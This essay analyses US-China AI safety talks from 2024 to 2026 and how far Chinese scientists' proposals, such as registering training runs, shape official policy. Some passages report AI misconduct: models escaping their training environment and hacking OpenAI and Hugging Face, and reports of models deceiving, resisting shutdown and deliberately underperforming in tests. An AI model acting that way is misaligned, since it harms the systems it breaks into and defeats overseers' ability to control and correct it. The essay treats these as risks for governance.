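American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments had promised such talks at a summit the previous November and confirmed them during Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China in April, according to Trivium China's *Talking about talking about AI safety* (2024). In the Washington Post, Dou quoted a senior American official as saying that the aim was to learn how each side defined risk and safety.

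Nothing official followed for two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, called the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for the official talks to resume, according to Concordia AI.

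Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would draw up best practices to keep the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The subject suits two rivals because neither has to accept a limit on its own laboratories.

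On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They held economic and trade talks and also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed on two things:

- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November;
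- a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The White House called the first item the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use that term for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, referred simply to artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The same summit also produced a separate agreement on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

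### Who leads for China, and which dialogue was the first

In a CCTV report carried by Wallstreetcn (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that He Lifeng and Bessent, the leads for China and the United States, had held their "first dialogue" on AI within the mechanism for trade consultations.

That statement is accurate with its qualification, but later accounts dropped it. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), an opinion article, referred to what others had described as the first government-to-government dialogue on AI between the two countries, but the Geneva meeting had taken place more than two years earlier. The New York meeting was the first on the trade track and, according to Xiao's chronology, the first official one of Trump's second term.

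He Lifeng, a trade negotiator, is senior enough to make a commitment on registration that several ministries would have to carry out. But he and Bessent also bargain over tariffs, and a dispute over chips or rare earths could stall the talks on AI. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that some past efforts were derailed by unrelated issues and others turned into exchanges of grievances. Any agreement on registers would also need technical staff from the agencies that deal with AI models, and it isn't clear from the announcements whether those agencies take part.

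### What is on the agenda

Most public descriptions of the agenda come from Bessent. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that in September he named AI agents that escape control among the main risks. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that in November, before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he said he hoped to build the incident channel with China and exchange norms for testing large models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that the dialogue would cover human oversight and assessing advanced models before deployment.

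Testing norms could eventually lead to a shared capability threshold, since two governments that measure cyberattack skills in the same way can also agree on a level that calls for action. The incident channel is less obviously connected to registration. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Models can therefore cause an international incident before release. A government that receives a call about such an incident would want to know quickly which of its companies were training a model capable of causing it, and a register of training runs would help. Neither government has publicly linked the incident channel to registration.

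Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set minimum guardrails, but did not specify any. It also reported that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that chips and export controls remained in dispute afterwards.

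At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). American opposition might stop an international registration scheme even if Beijing came to favour one. It also lets Xi call for coordination without saying which obligations China would accept. APEC members as a group had focused on safe deployment and responsible use, according to the Chinese chair of their senior officials' meeting, quoted in AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

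In the Chinese debate about these talks, the phrase "red lines" has also been used in a different sense from the scientists'. The opinion article in Yicai Global recommends "competitive red lines and a cooperation list", with the red lines marking sensitive fields, such as military AI and advanced chip design, where the two countries would keep strict restrictions. The scientists' red lines would apply to every AI system, whichever country built it.

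On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round of the formal dialogue as due that month. He pointed out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would bring the official talks close to the London statement's demand for testing before release, but not to the Beijing statement's demand for registering training runs.

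## How do analysts read the distance between the signatories and the state?

Chinese officials now use some of the language of AI safety, but analysts disagree about how much the scientists influenced this. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment credit the signatories with slowly bringing foreign ideas into Chinese institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites scientists and leaders together as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Other analysts think the government values safety talks mainly because they improve its image, or uses them to gain on the United States.

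The use of the scientists' terms in official texts gives the Carnegie view some support. The newer terms, including registration above a threshold, reached technical guidance and the founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but speeches by China's leaders mostly use terms that officials already had before the first dialogue.

### Policy entrepreneurs

Singer and colleagues call Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who put time and reputation into getting an idea adopted. They also think foreign summits and joint statements, including the one from Oxford, made it respectable in China to worry about catastrophic risks.

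The analysts' best evidence is CnAISDA, which some of the signatories wanted well before the state agreed to it. They also found signs that interest in AI safety had spread beyond Beijing. After the party called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in the People's Daily that China should research "frontier safety technology".

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan explains more fully why the state agreed to create an AI safety institute. Foreign contacts had told China that the network of these institutes would not consider inviting it unless it had its own. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The experts supplied the proposal, but the government mostly wanted to be included in the network. Singer and colleagues concede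 much of this. They think the government gave its backing mainly to take part in global discussions, and they describe the group as a minority in a policy community focused on development.

The government gives up very little by having an organisation that talks to foreigners, whereas a compulsory register would impose duties on Chinese companies. The same researchers wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025 that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them.

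Sheehan adds that the Chinese experts and officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while the powerful ones often have little experience of foreigners or interest in them. The obvious agency to run a register is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which built the country's compulsory registration and testing system. It serves a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Nobody on the first four IDAIS signatory lists works at the CAC.

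### Scientists and officials on one list

MIRI published its memo listing encouraging Chinese statements in April 2026 and had revised it twice by October. The October version has thirteen items, eight of which cite leaders, official bodies or an intergovernmental declaration. The other five concern CnAISDA or individual scholars, and Zeng Yi appears in four of those five.

Even without the scientists' statements, official ones support the modest claim that Chinese leaders want to be seen asking for international rules on AI. Xi accepted one such rule in November 2024, when he agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum against "reckless competition" between countries. Concordia AI reported that Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety before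 the Beijing summit of May 2026.

Including scientists makes MIRI's list more alarming but no more authoritative. Zeng warns of human extinction, while Premier Li Qiang, a few items away, asks for a governance framework with broad consensus. A reader could easily assume that Li shares Zeng's fear. To count the scientists' views as evidence of the state's willingness, MIRI would need an example of an official adopting a position because a scientist had argued for it, but it gives none. Neither half of the list mentions registration.

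The revisions made the memo both more careful and stronger. The July version introduced Xi's speech at the World AI Conference by saying he had warned that AI could escape human control. The October version removed that interpretation and kept only his words. It also added the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2026. TC260 wrote that AI was trending towards self-improvement, listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming in tests. The framework is much closer to the IDAIS red lines than anything in the leaders' speeches.

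In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also cites both Beijing's policy documents and the work of Chinese scientists abroad as evidence that China is open to dialogue. The scientists' travels show that the government lets them take part, which it could prevent, but not that it agrees with what participants sign at the meetings.

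### Safety as a diplomatic asset

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, accepts that some of the scientists may be sincere, but doubts that the government shares their priorities or that they can push back against it. He argues that an image of concern for safety may serve the state's wider interests in AI, even where those interests conflict with safety.

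Colville bases this on what the government tells its own people. The State Council's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among the benefits of the technology, ahead of security and economic growth. An expert commentary published with a later safety framework said it would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so make it easier for Chinese AI to expand abroad. He also points to open-source models. Chinese companies and industry associations know that criminals can misuse them, but Xi has promised the world more open-source cooperation, so a reversal would be very awkward. The export rules proposed in October 2026 fit his argument, because they would give open releases automatic licences.

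War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also describes a commercial benefit. If developing countries adopt Chinese AI standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there and American companies will find it harder.

Colville's argument is weaker if it implies that Chinese rules are only for show. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls them the most extensive and detailed in the world, and thinks China introduced them without dramatically slowing innovation. The rules on human-like chatbots have already led some platforms to suspend features. However, most of these rules deal with online content and consumer protection. They are evidence that Beijing will restrict its companies for those purposes, but not that it will do so for frontier safety.

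Colville and Singer's team at Carnegie disagree less than their tone suggests. A government that wants foreigners to trust its AI has a reason to listen to scientists whom foreigners respect, and those scientists can use this to get ideas adopted. The two accounts would differ over safety measures that get in the way of growth, where Colville expects the government to choose growth and Singer's team leaves the question open.

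### The suspicion that safety talk is a ploy

The panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Xue and Zeng in April 2026 drew the harshest criticism. In Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to President Trump, warned that America might slow itself down while Beijing sped up. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told Fox News that Americans should not partner with the Chinese Communist Party in discussions of AI's harms. According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng less than five months later.

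Grogan called Xue and Zeng "top Chinese AI officials", but they are academics with advisory posts. He conflated them with the state much as MIRI did, although he drew the opposite conclusion.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes a more serious case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. In the official talks of 2024, he writes, the Americans sent technical experts to explain shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Sheehan's list of the delegations suggests that the Chinese side included more than diplomats. The foreign ministry's North America department led it, but the CAC, the planning agency and the science and industry ministries also took part. McGuire may still be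 right about what they discussed.

None of these critics discusses the IDAIS statements, and their suspicions fit the registration clause poorly. Registration does not stop a training run, so it would hardly slow an American laboratory, and the signatories wanted it in China too. A call to halt superintelligence would be better evidence of a ploy, because a halt would suit a country that is behind much better than registration would. Zeng told the Sanders panel that he, Xue and Max Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for such a halt.

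Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the best case against the idea that the scientists are performing for foreigners. Most of the statements it examines were made in Chinese, many in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, with no attempt to promote them abroad. Experts avoid contradicting party guidelines, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view.

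According to the same article, some experts may talk about safety partly to look far-sighted. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, signed both the Beijing statement and the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training. He later said the world should invest as much in responding to AI's risks as in developing AI. But BAAI has not produced much safety research.

Participants in these talks have answered critics in different ways. Xue told the panel that it was inaccurate to describe AI as a race between the United States and China. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports Sanders as saying that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a former American official, said that Track 2 talks let people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability".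 That is a good reason to hold the talks, but it also means Beijing gives up nothing when a Chinese scientist signs.

The suspicion is mutual. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese observers believe the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small, to hold others back. Each side can explain the other's concern for safety as a tactic, so that explanation needs better evidence than the fact that a rival would benefit.

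### Three tests of influence

Three kinds of evidence could help to separate these accounts:

- **Terms.** If an official text uses a term only after the scientists did, they may have influenced it. If officials used it first, they probably did not need the scientists to suggest it.
- **Cost.** A government that wants only a good image will adopt phrases and avoid duties. One that has been persuaded will sooner or later accept a rule that its companies dislike.
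- **Signatures.** If people close to the ministries signed the registration clause, officials probably found it at least tolerable.

The signatures are mixed evidence of how close the signatories are to the state. Xue and Fu Ying, who know the government well, signed in Beijing. Nobody from a ministry think tank signed a text with the registration clause, though perhaps only because the organisers had not invited them.

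Beijing has so far accepted almost nothing that resembles the scientists' register. A column in Jewish World Review reports that only five of China's ten leading model developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, which suggests that nobody is forcing them to. Sheehan points to a committee worth watching, TC260, which has a new working group on AI safety and is turning the framework's list of risks into technical standards. If the CAC made one of those standards compulsory and it required developers to report large training runs, the state would have accepted a real burden. The lack of such burdens at present counts against a strong version of the Carnegie account, but it fits both a government that cares about its image and one that is trying to trick its rivals, since both would avoid them.

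### Following five terms

The texts have dates, so the test of terms can be applied in more detail. A dash in the table means that none of the earlier official texts discussed here contains the term.

| Term | First IDAIS statement to use it | Earlier official use | Later use in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Oxford, October 2023 | Science ministry's ethical norms, 2021; speech at the UN, July 2023 | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
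| Early warning | Venice, September 2024, with thresholds | Speech at the UN, July 2023, without thresholds | Politburo readout, April 2025, and Xi's speech, July 2026, both without thresholds |
| Red lines | Oxford, October 2023; listed in Beijing, March 2024 | – | CnAISDA document, February 2025 |
| Registration above a threshold | Oxford, October 2023 | – | TC260 framework, September 2024 |
| Deception by AI systems | Beijing, March 2024 | – | TC260 framework, September 2026 |

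The two terms that reached Xi's speech fail the test. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting and fourteen months before the one in Venice, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world needed "risk warning and response mechanisms" and had to prevent risks beyond human control. The Venice meeting added a capability threshold that triggers the warning. That threshold has not appeared in the leaders' texts, and even CnAISDA's document includes it only in English.

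The 2021 norms, which include human control, came from the expert committee that Xue chaired, and Sheehan writes that principles from the science ministry's committees later influenced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Xue, a future signatory, therefore probably helped shape what Chinese leaders say about AI, but he did so through a ministry's own committee two years before the first dialogue.

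The timing is consistent with the phrase "red lines" having spread from the dialogues to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). However, the signatories lead CnAISDA, so its use of the phrase shows that they brought their own language into a new institution, not that anyone else in government adopted it.

Registration above a threshold is the most important case. TC260 recommended it six months after the Beijing statement, so the timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced the recommendation. But the drafters could also have taken the idea from the 2023 American executive order or the EU's AI Act, which both used compute thresholds. Showing that the scientists made the difference would require drafts of the framework or interviews with the people who wrote it. The case of "deception" has the same weakness, because TC260 could have learned about it directly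 from the industry reports it discusses.

Two of the five terms appear in guidance for China's own developers, which doesn't fit the idea that Chinese safety language exists only to mislead foreigners. The results are compatible with the views of both Colville and the Carnegie researchers. The scientists' specific ideas have reached technical committees, where they create no obligations, but not the speeches or the binding rules.

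The signatories and the state may also mean different things by the same term. An associate professor at CISS argues in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that countries now compete to define AI risk. According to the essay, China competes by calling AI safety a "global public good", an idea that challenges Western dominance. The same idea is in the title of the Venice statement, whose signatories used the phrase to argue for common safety measures. If Chinese diplomats adopt the phrase, they may mainly mean that a few rich countries should not write the rules.

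### The Cold War comparison

Silicon UK quotes the Beijing signatories as writing that scientists and governments together "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War. The earliest agreement that Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which came six years after the first conference. Under the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

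The order of events does not show how much the scientists contributed. Gardels doesn't explain how their discussions reached the negotiators, and he is not neutral, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice dialogue. McGuire credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He writes that nuclear negotiations between the two powers had produced nothing substantive before it, and that they signed the test ban and a crisis hotline agreement within nine months of it. The two explanations could both be right, since the scientists may have prepared ideas that leaders had no strong reason to use until the crisis frightened them.

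At least three conditions helped. Scientists on both sides could get their governments to listen, and the Soviet scientists were especially close to theirs. The leaders had just come through a crisis that could have killed millions of their own people. The treaty covered tests that each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes, because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

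China today meets the first condition fairly well, though the scientists' access to officials is easier to document than its effects.

The second condition has not been met. McGuire points out that China was never a party to anything like the Cuban crisis, and AI has not yet caused a comparable one. The closest event is the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which developers contained with the help of an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to an article on the Tsinghua CISS website. The escape gave both countries something concrete to discuss but did not threaten either government. Singer and colleagues expect that a major accident could quickly shift Beijing's attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. If that happens, the register proposal already in a TC260 document could soon become useful.

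The third condition is only partly met. Nobody can detect a training run from abroad as reliably as an atmospheric nuclear explosion, but this matters only once governments want to rely on each other's registers.

McGuire reports that leading military thinkers in China believe arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Among American opponents of dialogue, Butler says in *Bernie the Dupe* that the Soviets often broke their agreements and that only American strength made them comply. A scientist who appeals to the Cold War in Beijing or Washington may therefore remind officials why they distrust such agreements.

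Sheehan thinks the two countries can make progress without that kind of trust. He proposes that each adopt safety measures for its own reasons and use talks to learn what the other is doing. In his view, a long conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. American officials could try this with registration by asking the CAC how it would find out about a very large training run before the model was released. A detailed answer would show that someone with the power to create a register had worked on the problem, though it would not commit China to creating one.
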